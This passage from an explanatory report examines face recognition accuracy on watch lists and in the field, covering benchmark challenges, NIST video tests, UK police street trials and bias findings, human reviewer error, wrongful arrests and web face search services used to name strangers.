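DaliFace shows the opposite pattern, coming third in the closed-set test but eighth at the strictest setting, behind EnsembET, which identified only half of the faces in the closed-set test. But the order in the last column may be unreliable, because a rate of 0.001 false identifications per image allows only about 20 in the whole test. A few wrong labels could change the order, and Kasım and colleagues suspect that some of the people labelled as unknown are on the list.

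The results are also lower than those from Labeled Faces in the Wild. In 2015, the seven combined networks found 56% of the listed faces on a list of 1,000 people at an FPIR of 1%. Nine years later, the best system in the challenge found 37% on a list of the same length at a similar false alarm rate. It had better software and ten gallery pictures of each person instead of one, but the harder photographs outweighed both advantages.

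All of these figures use thresholds chosen on the test photographs. The organisers also tried setting the thresholds on a separate set of photographs from the same campus. With those thresholds, some systems made about as many false identifications as intended, but others were far from the intended number.

### Does the objection hold for newer networks?

The challenge indirectly tests the argument by Günther and colleagues, because the same team entered both AdaFace and MEL. AdaFace compares templates by raw cosine similarity. MEL retrains AdaFace's templates with pictures of 1,600 strangers from the campus, so that strangers form a compact group away from the listed people.

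The retraining helped a little at strict settings. MEL found about one percentage point more of the listed faces than AdaFace at 0.01 and 0.001 false identifications per image, but 3.5 points fewer at one false identification per image. The gain may be overstated, because some of the 1,600 strangers could appear again in the test photographs, which would make them known unknowns.

JointFaceDetectID was also trained specifically to handle strangers, and it did much worse than AdaFace. Its first stage of training used only 3,966 people. Kasım and colleagues blame its poor results on this small number and expect larger training sets to help.

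The objection therefore seems right in principle but less important than it was in 2017. With a strong modern network, learning from strangers changed the results by less than DERMALOG's systems gained at the strict end using ordinary similarity scores. We can't tell how much of DERMALOG's lead comes from its quality filter and how much from its network. MEL is closer to LDA than to the EVM, so a modern network combined with the EVM might do better.

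### Real surveillance images

The Colorado photographs came from a high-resolution camera at one location. For *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018), Cheng, Zhu and Gong collected 463,507 face images of 15,573 people from real surveillance footage, where faces are small and blurred.

CentreFace, the best of the five networks tested, ranked the right person first in 29.9% of closed-set surveillance searches, compared with 65.2% on MegaFace, a benchmark of web photographs with a million extra faces in the gallery. The right person was among its top 20 candidates in 61.1% of the surveillance searches. That rate fell to 13.8% when false alarms were limited to 10% of strangers, and to 3.1% when they were limited to 1%.

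A second network, SphereFace, was almost as good as CentreFace in the closed-set test, with 29.3% at rank 1. But at an FPIR of 1%, it found 1.0% of the listed faces, a third as many as CentreFace.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the five networks on an earlier version of the Colorado photographs and on an equally large sample of their own images. The table gives the share of listed faces found within the top 20 candidates at an FPIR of 1%.

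| Network | Colorado photographs | Surveillance images |
|---|---|---|
| CentreFace | 80.7% | 13.0% |
| FaceNet | 66.3% | 16.0% |
| SphereFace | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| VggFace | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| DeepID2 | 10.0% | 4.6% |

The best network on the Colorado photographs came third on the surveillance images, although the task and the false alarm rate were the same for both. So even with a proper watch-list test, an operator may choose the wrong system if the test pictures differ from those the operator's camera will produce.

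The team tried sharpening the images with several super-resolution methods, which add plausible detail to a small picture, and found them ineffective for recognising surveillance faces.

These networks are old, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current software can do. Newer networks should do better on the same images, but no result here shows by how much.

### How NIST scores a video

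A video gives the software more chances than a photograph does to catch a good view of a face. NIST tested face recognition on video in its Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE), first in 2015 and again in 2024. MeriTalk reported that the first test covered 36 algorithms from 16 companies. The second covered 31 algorithms from 11 developers (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025, *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*).

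NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* explains that the people in the 2015 videos were mostly unaware of the cameras. They were not trying to avoid recognition, and NIST did not include detecting evasion in either test. The results therefore apply to a listed person who walks past without thinking about the camera, and may overstate accuracy for one who keeps their head down.

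An algorithm follows each face from frame to frame, and the resulting sequence is called a track. Tracks often break. If a woman walks behind a pillar, the software may treat her as a new person when she reappears. In an example from Hom and colleagues, the software splits one woman, Marcia, into three tracks and searches the gallery three times. With a threshold of 4.0, the searches give these results:

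| Track | Top candidate | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary | 3.142 | no |
| 2 | Mary | 2.901 | no |
| 3 | Marcia | 4.498 | yes |

NIST counts this as a success because at least one track led to the right name above the threshold. It does not penalise the broken track or the two failed searches. This scoring suits a guard who needs only one alarm to stop a wanted person.

When several people appear in one clip, NIST scores each of them separately. An algorithm that finds the same listed man in two tracks gets credit once. For false alarms, NIST uses videos of people who are not in the gallery:

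FPIR = strangers with at least one track at or above T ÷ all strangers in the videos

Suppose a clip shows two strangers. The software splits the first stranger into three tracks, two of which raise false alarms, and the second stranger raises none. The FPIR is 1/2, because the first stranger counts only once. A guard might still have to respond to both alarms, so FPIR can understate the work false alarms cause.

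Calculating the false positive identification rate (FPIR) requires knowing how many people appear in the video. The algorithm's own count is unreliable because broken tracks make it too high and missed faces make it too low. In 2015, NIST did not know how many people were in its footage, so it could report only the number of false positives. In 2024, it had videos with a known number of people, so it could report FPIR.

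### Video results in 2015 and 2024

Hom and colleagues compare the best miss rates from the two tests on six sets of videos, fixing the number of false positives for each set.

| Scene | People in the gallery | Footage | False positives | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 minutes | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage | 4,800 | 48 minutes | 1 | 45% | 0% |
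| Sports arena | 480 | 133 hours | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 hours | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 hours | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 12 hours | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The zeros are rounded, so the true miss rates could be almost 0.5%, but the improvement is still large. On the concourse, the best algorithm in 2015 missed about one listed person in three, and the best in 2024 missed one in 20.

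Of these scenes, the concourse is the most like an airport watch-list search, though its gallery is far larger than most such lists would be. If NIST counted the false positives over all 48 hours of footage, the system raised about one false alarm every five hours, which many operators would accept. But the number of passers-by is unknown, so we cannot tell how many false alarms a busier concourse would have. The concourse and arena videos also have only 50 actors each, so a few people who are unusually easy or hard to recognise could shift the miss rates.

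The scenes are hard to compare because the false positive counts and the amount of footage differ, but a long gallery was not the main difficulty. The boarding gate had one of the two longest galleries and a miss rate near zero, while video journalism had a gallery of under 1,000 people and the highest miss rate. Hom and colleagues explain that the journalism videos often show celebrities with their heads turned well away from the camera, and that the enrolled pictures are also uncontrolled.

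The best algorithm may also differ from scene to scene, so one product may not achieve all six results. The slides repeatedly warn that the choice of algorithm matters. NIST also allowed the software up to 1.5 seconds per person for each video frame on one processor core. A live system would need more hardware or have to skip frames to keep up.

### Recognition at 300 and 650 metres

The 2024 test added videos taken from far away, in which atmospheric turbulence (warm and cool air bending the light) makes faces shimmer and blur. NIST filmed cooperative people through a long lens, searched a gallery of 48,000, and set the threshold for an FPIR of 1%.

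Recognition was possible at 300 metres, even in strong turbulence, though some algorithms did much better than others. Accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond.

The 300-metre result comes with a false alarm rate (FPIR) of 1%, which is 20 times as high as in the casino example. The subjects were also cooperating, and the test used a long lens, which an ordinary street camera lacks. The result shows that distance alone does not protect someone from being recognised by a well-equipped observer, but it does not show that a city's existing cameras could recognise people that far away.

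The slides are still the main public source for the 2024 test. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) gave late 2024 or early 2025 as the date for a public report, and the slides later gave mid-2025. NIST does not appear to have published the report as of December 2026, so outsiders cannot yet compare most of the algorithms or check the results in detail.

### Predicting watch-list accuracy from easier tasks

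Progress on one task usually comes with progress on the others, as one would expect, since verification and both kinds of search use the same templates. The best miss rates in NIST's tests have fallen greatly on both still photographs and video. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) reports a similar pattern for FarSight, a system that combines face, body shape and gait to recognise people at long range. FarSight accepted 34.1 percentage points more same-person pairs than its predecessor at a false match rate of 0.1%. In closed-set search, its rate of placing the right person in the top 20 rose by 17.8%, and in open-set search at an FPIR of 1%, its misses fell by 34.3%.

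A poor score on an easier task is also good evidence of a poor watch-list system. On the same photographs and gallery, a watch-list search at rank 1 cannot find more people than a closed-set search, because each match must also pass a threshold. ET identified 29% of listed faces in the closed-set test, so a watch-list search could not have identified more than 29% at any threshold. NIST's new entry rule for the one-to-many track, which Singal reported, applies a similar idea.

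A good score on an easier task is much weaker evidence of watch-list accuracy, because the threshold can remove almost any share of the hits. The drop also varies between systems, so no standard correction applies. Between BLUFR's verification and watch-list tests, the commercial matcher's score fell 22 percentage points and the earlier network's fell 51.

The Watchlist Challenge suggests that closed-set rankings can help a buyer only up to a point. Across all ten systems, the rank correlation between closed-set results and those at the strictest watch-list setting is 0.66, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. Among the five best closed-set systems, it is −0.6, so those that did better on the closed-set test tended to do worse on the watch list. Five systems are too few to establish a rule, especially as two are near-copies from one company. A buyer could reasonably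 use closed-set scores to rule out the weakest systems, then choose among the rest by testing them with strangers, on pictures from the intended camera and at the false alarm rate the guards can handle.

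## What do field trials and human reviewers add to the laboratory figures?

NIST tests software on photographs of people whose identities it already knows. When police park a camera van in a shopping street, the result also depends on the light, the crowd, the age of the watch-list photographs and the officer who reads the alert. Field trials measure some of these effects. Police forces also publish records of their deployments, but those records cannot show how many people on the watch list walked past unnoticed.

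### Counting by image, by person and by operator

To measure misses in the field, a tester has to put volunteers on the watch list and record every time they walk past the camera. *Metrics & Terminology for Identification System Performance* (Mansfield, 2010) describes an early trial of this kind, from 2004. A camera filmed a corridor while staff went about their normal work. Radio tags in their passes recorded who was there, and infrared beams counted people and detected which way they were walking. The testers therefore knew who had walked past without relying on the software under test.

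Mansfield, of the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), distinguishes three viewpoints for measuring the results. Suppose a man on the watch list walks past a camera that captures 20 images of his face. Three of the images match his photograph on the list above the threshold, but the officer on duty dismisses the alert.

| Viewpoint | What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Each face image that the software extracts | 3 hits out of 20 |
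| Subject | Each person who passes the camera | 1 hit out of 1 |
| Operator | What the staff can handle and act on | A missed man |

Counting results by image is easy but leaves out anyone whose face the software never found. A count by person is closer to actual use, though someone has to work out which images belong to whom. The operator cares about false alarms per hour and the chance of catching someone, which depend on how many people pass the camera and how many of them are on the watch list.

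### The National Physical Laboratory's street tests

The laboratory's main tests of police systems count results by person. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested NEC's NeoFace for the Metropolitan Police, London's main force. Its later *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same footage to test the software that Essex Police uses.

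The footage comes from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The 401 volunteers, who came from acting agencies and the police cadets, mingled with about 132,000 members of the public. They made 3,988 walks past the cameras, about ten each, and staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge for each walk. The volunteers were told to walk normally and not to look down at their phones.

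The testers ran the recorded video through the software twice. In the first run, the watch list held the volunteers' portraits and about 180,000 police custody photographs of other people. In the second run, the testers removed the volunteers' portraits, so any alert on a volunteer was false. When two cameras recorded the same walk, the testers merged the sightings. They counted a walk as a miss if the software never found the face.

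| Threshold | Listed volunteers found | False alarm rate, all volunteers | False alarm rate, Black women | False alarm rate, white volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 5.02% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.33% | 0% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Police watch lists hold far fewer than 180,000 images, so the National Physical Laboratory used the N × FMR rule to reduce the false alarm rates in proportion to list size. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, it expects one false alarm per 5,700 people for a list of 18,000 images, and one per 57,000 for a list of 1,800.

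These forecasts rest on very few events. At a threshold of 55, there were seven false alarms involving three people. The group averages imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, whom the software wrongly matched on about half of her walks. The other two came from one Asian man and one Black man. A person with a lookalike on the list can expect to be stopped repeatedly.

The laboratory classes the software as equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences in false alarms between groups are not statistically significant. But false alarms affected only three people at that threshold, so the test could hardly have detected a difference. At a threshold of 40, there were many more false alarms. The rate was 10.24% for Black women and 0.24% for white women, and the differences by ethnicity, sex and age were all significant. Some difference probably remains at 55, but false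 alarms are too rare at that threshold to measure it with 401 people.

Whether the difference matters also depends on the size of the watch-list. College of Policing guidance suggests that fewer than one person in 1,000 should set off a false alarm. At a threshold of 50, the false-alarm rate for Black women would exceed that limit with a list of 18,000 images but not with one of 1,800, so the National Physical Laboratory considers the setting inequitable with the larger list and equitable with the smaller one.

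Hit rates varied more by place and day than by group. At 55 they ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, but the volunteers also differed from day to day, which may have contributed to the difference.

The 89% average is probably higher than a police force would achieve. The watch-list portraits were taken on the same day as the walks, in even light, whereas a wanted person's photograph may be years old. The weather was bright, and nobody was trying to avoid the cameras.

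The earlier test of NEC's NeoFace produced a similar pattern. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that, with a list of 178,000 images, the test produced no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 or above and eight at thresholds of 0.60 to 0.62. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the test was a snapshot of one version of one system. His objection matters in practice because a figure in the debate over Essex came from the NEC test, although Essex uses Corsight, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

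### A second trial of the Essex system

Essex Police also commissioned a field trial from the University of Cambridge. In Chelmsford, 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans during live deployments. According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, the system correctly identified about half of those on the watch list. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that the trial used a threshold of 55, the setting at which the laboratory identification rate was 89%.

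A gap of almost 40 percentage points is far larger than any difference between groups in the laboratory's test. The camera positions, the light, the watch-list photographs and the software version could all contribute to the gap. The laboratory also processed saved video, while the Cambridge actors walked past a system in live use. To find the hit rate at a particular site, an operator would need to send volunteers past the cameras there.

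The Cambridge team found that the software was significantly better at identifying Black men than other groups. The laboratory test showed the same tendency (94% for Black men and 86% for white men at 55), but the difference could have been due to chance. A higher hit rate disadvantages Black men here, because the police will catch a larger share of wanted Black men than of wanted people in other groups.

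Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge results and later settled on a threshold of 55. In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force maintains that neither study found disproportionate false identifications. That is a fair account of the laboratory's results at 55, but at 50 and below the differences were significant.

The police chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, told the force that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would find 1.7% more listed people but raise false alarms by 0.23%, and that this was not necessarily worth it. The 0.23% figure matches the results for a list of 180,000 images. On a list of 1,800, the increase would be about one extra false alarm per 43,000 passers-by. The case for 55 over 51 is therefore weaker for a short list than the percentages suggest, though most of the extra false alarms might fall on Black women.

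### The search of the Police National Database

Police also use face recognition after a crime, to search stored photographs for an unknown suspect. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025) describes the Police National Database as an intelligence system that UK forces use to share information. The full results of that evaluation are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

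The testers enrolled portraits of the same volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs and searched for them with other pictures, including selfies and smartphone photographs. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. The testers then ran 3,914 searches with the volunteers' portraits removed from the gallery.

| Threshold | Enrolled people found | False positive rate, all | False positive rate, Black women | False positive rate, white people |
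|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 11.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for people who were not in the gallery produced a false candidate about one time in ten for Black women and about one time in 2,500 for white people.

A false alarm in the street harms the passer-by, whereas one in a database search harms somebody in the gallery, who may become a suspect without having been near the crime. When the searches were spread evenly over six groups by sex and ethnicity, 37% of the top candidates above a threshold of 0.7 were Black women and 4% were white men. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, the share of Black women fell to 9% and the share of white men rose to 29%. The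 choice of whom to search for can affect the mix of false candidates more than the software does.

The hit rates apply to good pictures. The volunteers' faces had about 200 pixels between the eyes, almost twice as many as NIST's average mugshot, and were generally unblurred and facing the camera. The hit rate could be much lower for stills from a shop camera. The gallery was also small for a national system, so false positives may be more common in real searches.

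The laboratory has since tested the likely replacement, software intended for a new national matching service. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) introduces that test.

### False alarms per face and per alert

Researchers from the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project at the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live face recognition in London. They could verify only eight of 42 matches as correct, or 19%, which became the best-known figure among critics of the technology. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, treats the other 34 matches as misidentifications. Some may have been correct, because police cannot check the identity of someone they do not stop.

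The force's recent figures are very different. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. The force gives the false alert rate as 0.0003%. Its later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, refers to 12 false alerts "last year" from a similar number of faces.

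The software has improved a great deal since 2019, but the two figures also have different denominators. The 81% from the early trials is a share of alerts, and the 0.0003% is a share of faces. As in the casino example, a system that rarely flags a passer-by can still be wrong in most of its alerts.

In one extreme case, a British Transport Police pilot at London stations had scanned more than 330,000 faces by June 2026 and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

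| Deployment | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | Over 3 million | At least 962 | 10 | 0.0003% | At most about 1% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The table assumes that each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert. The two forces had the same false alarm rate per face, but almost all of one force's alerts were correct and the other's only alert was wrong. The rate per face measures a passer-by's risk of a false alert, while an officer deciding how to approach somebody after an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false.

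Neither figure shows how many listed people the cameras missed. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rail pilot had scanned over 500,000 faces by September, still with one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. Perhaps no listed person passed the cameras, or perhaps the system failed to recognise some who did. Settling this would require adding volunteers to the list and counting how many the system recognises as they pass.

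The same gap undermines Sussex Police's claim that its system is "100 percent" accurate. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that the claim is based on 61 alerts from 180,000 faces, all of them correct. If another 61 people on the watch list had walked past undetected, the hit rate would have been 50%, and the force could still have made the same claim.

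False alerts are now so rare that a single deployment gives little information about their rate. A pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon recorded one false alert in 470,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Essex has had none in 353,000 scans since resuming, according to a company announcement reported by Biometric Update. Even if the true rate were one in 118,000, that many scans would produce no false alerts about one time in 20. But the laboratory's forecast for a watch list of 1,800 implies about six, so it may be too high for Essex. This may be because the laboratory's volunteers and custody photographs included ethnic groups in equal or nearly equal numbers, though some of those groups are much less common in Essex, and its white volunteers had no false alerts at that threshold.

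Eight of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's system falsely flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people passing the cameras were Black. If half were, and everyone had the same risk of being falsely flagged, eight or more of the ten would be Black about 5% of the time, and if 40% were, about 1% of the time. So the force's claim holds only if roughly half the crowd was Black, or if something else, such as the make-up of the watch list, explains the imbalance.

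The London record also contains a little evidence about human review. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Counting errors by the officers' decisions gives six instead of ten. The record doesn't show how many correct alerts officers wrongly dismissed.

A short stop can still be unpleasant. In February 2024 the system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, who told the BBC that the resulting stop was "intimidating" and "aggressive". He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the force's use of the technology in court and lost.

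### The Oxford critique and the case for the software

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), of the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* that laboratory scores as high as 99.95% do not reflect real use, because benchmark images are too clean, galleries too small and test subjects unrepresentative. The psychologists Ritchie and Gray take the opposite view in *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, citing low error rates from NIST and the National Physical Laboratory. They add that people do far worse at the same kind of task.

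The Cambridge trial strongly supports the critics on image quality. The system there found about half of the listed actors, while the 16 leading algorithms that Ritchie and Gray cite from NIST miss fewer than 1% of enrolled people in still images. But poor images seem mainly to cause misses. The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in a year, which shows that a high threshold can keep false alarms rare even on the street. Canmetin and colleagues illustrate their argument with the 8 of 42 figure, but that is a share of alerts from old software, so it is poor evidence of a current system's false alarm rate.

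Ritchie and Gray note that some companies search hundreds of millions of web photographs, whereas NIST's largest gallery holds 12 million people. Their point about gallery size doesn't apply to police watch lists, which are far smaller than either. The algorithms they cite had a false positive rate of 0.3%. If that was for a gallery of 12 million, the N × FMR rule gives 0.0003% for a list of 12,000, the same rate that the Metropolitan Police has recorded. NIST's gallery is therefore too small to represent a web search but, judged by list length alone, it is a much harder test than a street deployment.

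The evidence on demographics gives the software's defenders less support. Ritchie and Gray write that the systems used in the UK are not less accurate on non-white faces, and that the police database search returns the right person 99% of the time. The laboratory's hit rate for that search is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80, where the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for white people. At 0.90 the difference in false positives disappears, but the search misses 13% of enrolled Black people and 9% of enrolled white people. Their claim holds for the search without a threshold, where almost every search succeeded, but all of those searches were for people in the gallery.

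Canmetin and colleagues also object that the laboratory tested too few people aged 12 to 18 and none under 12. The Corsight test includes a group aged 12 to 20, with a hit rate of 87% and no false alarms at a threshold of 55. This gives some reassurance about older teenagers but no evidence about younger children.

The comparison with people rests on tests in which participants decide whether two photographs show the same person. Ritchie and Gray cite error rates of up to 32.5% on one such test and 34% on another. These figures support using software to search a gallery, which no person could do well. They also cast doubt on human review, one of the usual safeguards, because people prone to these errors have to check the software's candidates.

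### Reviewers and lists of eight

In investigation mode, the reviewer has to reject the false candidates that the software returns when the person being searched for is not in the gallery. This is harder than comparing random pairs of strangers, because the software has picked the most similar faces out of thousands or millions.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how well people review the matches suggested by a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. Participants saw an applicant's photograph and eight candidates that the software had chosen from a large passport database, and had to decide whether any of the eight was the applicant. They made errors on more than 50% of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's.

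In a second experiment, passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better than both groups, so practice alone seems to help much less than training, selection or both.

Errors of this size can cancel most of the benefit of a better algorithm. Suppose the software puts the right person on the list in 99% of searches and the reviewer recognises that person half the time. Together they find 49.5% of the people sought. Improving the software to 99.9% would raise this to 49.95%, while a reviewer who was right 70% of the time would raise it to 69.3% with the original software.

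If a reviewer wrongly accepts a candidate in one of every ten lists that contain no correct answer, a hundred searches for people outside the gallery will produce ten false leads, however good the software is. The National Physical Laboratory notes that more than one officer typically checks the candidates in a British search. A second officer with the same error rate would reduce the ten false leads to one if the two officers' errors were independent, but a close lookalike will probably fool both.

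A threshold reduces the problem only if the user keeps to it. Suppose a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, so the user lowers the threshold to 42 and gets two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. The reviewer should treat these two faces with more suspicion than candidates that passed the original threshold. Clearview AI, whose software searches photographs from the web, offers a procedure of this kind for lowering the threshold.

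*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Super-recognizers, and Machines* (Phillips and colleagues, 2018) compared several groups on difficult pairs of photographs. Examiners, less specialised reviewers and "super-recognisers" (people with a natural talent for faces) performed about equally well as groups. Individual scores varied widely within each group, and four of the groups included someone with a perfect score. A police force would therefore do better to test its reviewers than to rely on their job titles.

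People also have some advantages over software. They are good at recognising people they know well, and in a sharp picture they may tell twins apart or rule out a candidate by a small feature such as a scar. These strengths help little when the face is unfamiliar and the still is blurred.

### Wrongful arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search using a poor surveillance image had returned his driving-licence photograph. As Hill reported in The New York Times that year, the search result carried a warning that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. Detectives then showed a line-up that included his photograph to a security contractor, who picked him. She had watched the shop's video but had not seen the theft.

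The line-up did not independently confirm the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor was comparing him with her memory of the same video, so an innocent lookalike would be likely to pass both tests. An eyewitness would have been somewhat better, but any witness can pick a lookalike found by the software. Evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as a phone record or an alibi, could have distinguished Williams from the thief.

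The police had a better picture in Nijeer Parks's case. In 2019, a suspect in a hotel theft in Woodbridge, New Jersey, gave officers a fake driving licence before fleeing. A face recognition search of the licence photograph led to Parks, and an officer agreed that he looked like the man. Parks spent ten days in jail, although he had been about 30 miles away and could later support this with a money transfer receipt. In both cases, the police treated resemblance as identification and did not check where the man they arrested had been until after the arrest.

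The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail over an assault after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Better software might have avoided some of these matches, but a reviewer could have ruled Woodruff out by looking at the footage.

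Nine cases cannot give an error rate, because many wrongful arrests may never come to light and nobody has a national count of searches. For scale, the Federation of American Scientists reports that New York's police made 2,878 arrests after face recognition searches in the first five years of use. The cases are better evidence about procedure, since they show that a person can approve a false match and other officers can act on it without further checks.

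The pharmacy chain Rite Aid relied on shop staff to check matches. Between 2012 and 2020, its camera system compared customers with a list of suspected shoplifters, and employees confronted people, ordered some to leave and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists blames poor photographs, inadequate training and the decision to use the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. The false positive rate was also higher in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities. Staff had little chance of correcting these errors because they could only check a bad match against the same poor photograph.

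## How does someone attacking privacy differ from a watch-list operator?

A watch-list operator such as a casino has a few seconds to act on each alarm, while someone who wants to name one stranger can spend a weekend on a single photograph. Because of differences like this, an attacker may do much better or much worse than the published watch-list results.

| | Watch-list operator | Someone attacking privacy |
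|---|---|---|
| Goal | Notice listed people in a crowd | Name one person, or find out more about them |
| Gallery | A list that the operator chose, often a few hundred or thousand people | Anything searchable, from a small dataset to billions of web pictures |
| Number of targets | Everyone who passes | Often one |
| Images of each target | Whatever the camera gets in a few seconds | As many as the attacker can take or find |
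| Outside knowledge | Almost none about a passer-by | Often a city, a rough age, a job or some friends |
| Cost of a false match | Staff time, complaints, perhaps a lawsuit | A few wasted minutes, though it may badly harm the person wrongly named |
| Time for review | Seconds | Hours or weeks |
| Ability to retry | Little, once the person has walked past | Another photograph, another service, or the same search next year |

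An attacker can succeed much more often by searching with several photographs of the same person. Suppose half of all passers-by have a photograph in the gallery, and one search finds such a person 60% of the time. A single search then succeeds for 30% of passers-by. If the attacker has five photographs of each target and the searches fail independently, the success rate rises to 49%. It can't exceed 50%, because the other half of passers-by aren't in the gallery.

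### Naming a passer-by through a web face search

A man photographs a woman on a train and uploads the picture to a face search engine. It returns similar faces from the web, with links to the pages where they appear, and he checks the results until he finds her. The closest standard measure of how well such a search works is the cumulative match characteristic, the share of enrolled people who appear in the results he is willing to check.

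In NIST's tests, this share is close to 100% for good portraits. But it covers only people in the gallery, and it doesn't show whether he would recognise her in the results or whether the page gives her name. His candid photograph is also worse than a portrait, so it may bring up more convincing wrong faces. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) cites work by Bhatta and colleagues in which blur or low resolution significantly raised the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

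Big technology companies have been wary of offering such a search. The reporter Hill told Michigan Public (2023) that Google's Eric Schmidt said in 2011 that it was the only technology Google had developed and then decided was too dangerous to release.

Smaller companies now sell it. PimEyes says on its own page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, that its service searches more than 10 billion images in under five seconds. A user can upload up to five photographs at a time. The cheapest of its three plans allows 75 searches a day, and the top plan has no limit. PimEyes presents the service as a way to find pictures of oneself, but the Star Tribune reported in *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* that nothing stopped users from searching for somebody else. A rival, FaceCheck.ID, openly offers in *Reverse Image Search* to "find anyone online".

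PimEyes advertises 99.5% accuracy in one part of the page and 98% in another, without explaining how it measured either. If both were hit rates, the second would mean four times as many misses as the first. A passer-by can't work out from either figure how likely a stranger is to find out their name.

The owner of PimEyes, Giorgi Gobronidze, gave Biometric Update a different account of the technology. He said that PimEyes keeps 3.5 billion "photographic indexes" based on general features such as shapes, colours and contrast, and that it cannot be 100% accurate because it does not use biometric matching. That seems to conflict with the company's website, which advertises "advanced face recognition technology". If he is right, PimEyes might be better at finding copies of a picture than at matching a new photograph of the same person, and NIST's results would be a poor guide to its accuracy.

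In the best documented success, activists used PimEyes to identify at least 20 US immigration officers, according to a September 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025) that cites Politico. One activist, Dominick Skinner, claimed that the technology works if at least 35% of the face is visible. The letter does not give the number of officers they tried to identify, so the success rate could be 80% (20 of 25) or 1% (20 of 2,000).

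No independent tester appears to have published a hit rate for PimEyes in 2025 or 2026. Outsiders also know little about many of its competitors. Silverman (2025) sent questionnaires to nine services for *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more* and reported that some would not say who owned them.

Searching can be risky for the person who uploads a picture, or for the person in it. Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026) reports that ClarityCheck, a people-search service, left more than nine million image files open to the public, including photographs of children.

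### Redrawing a masked face

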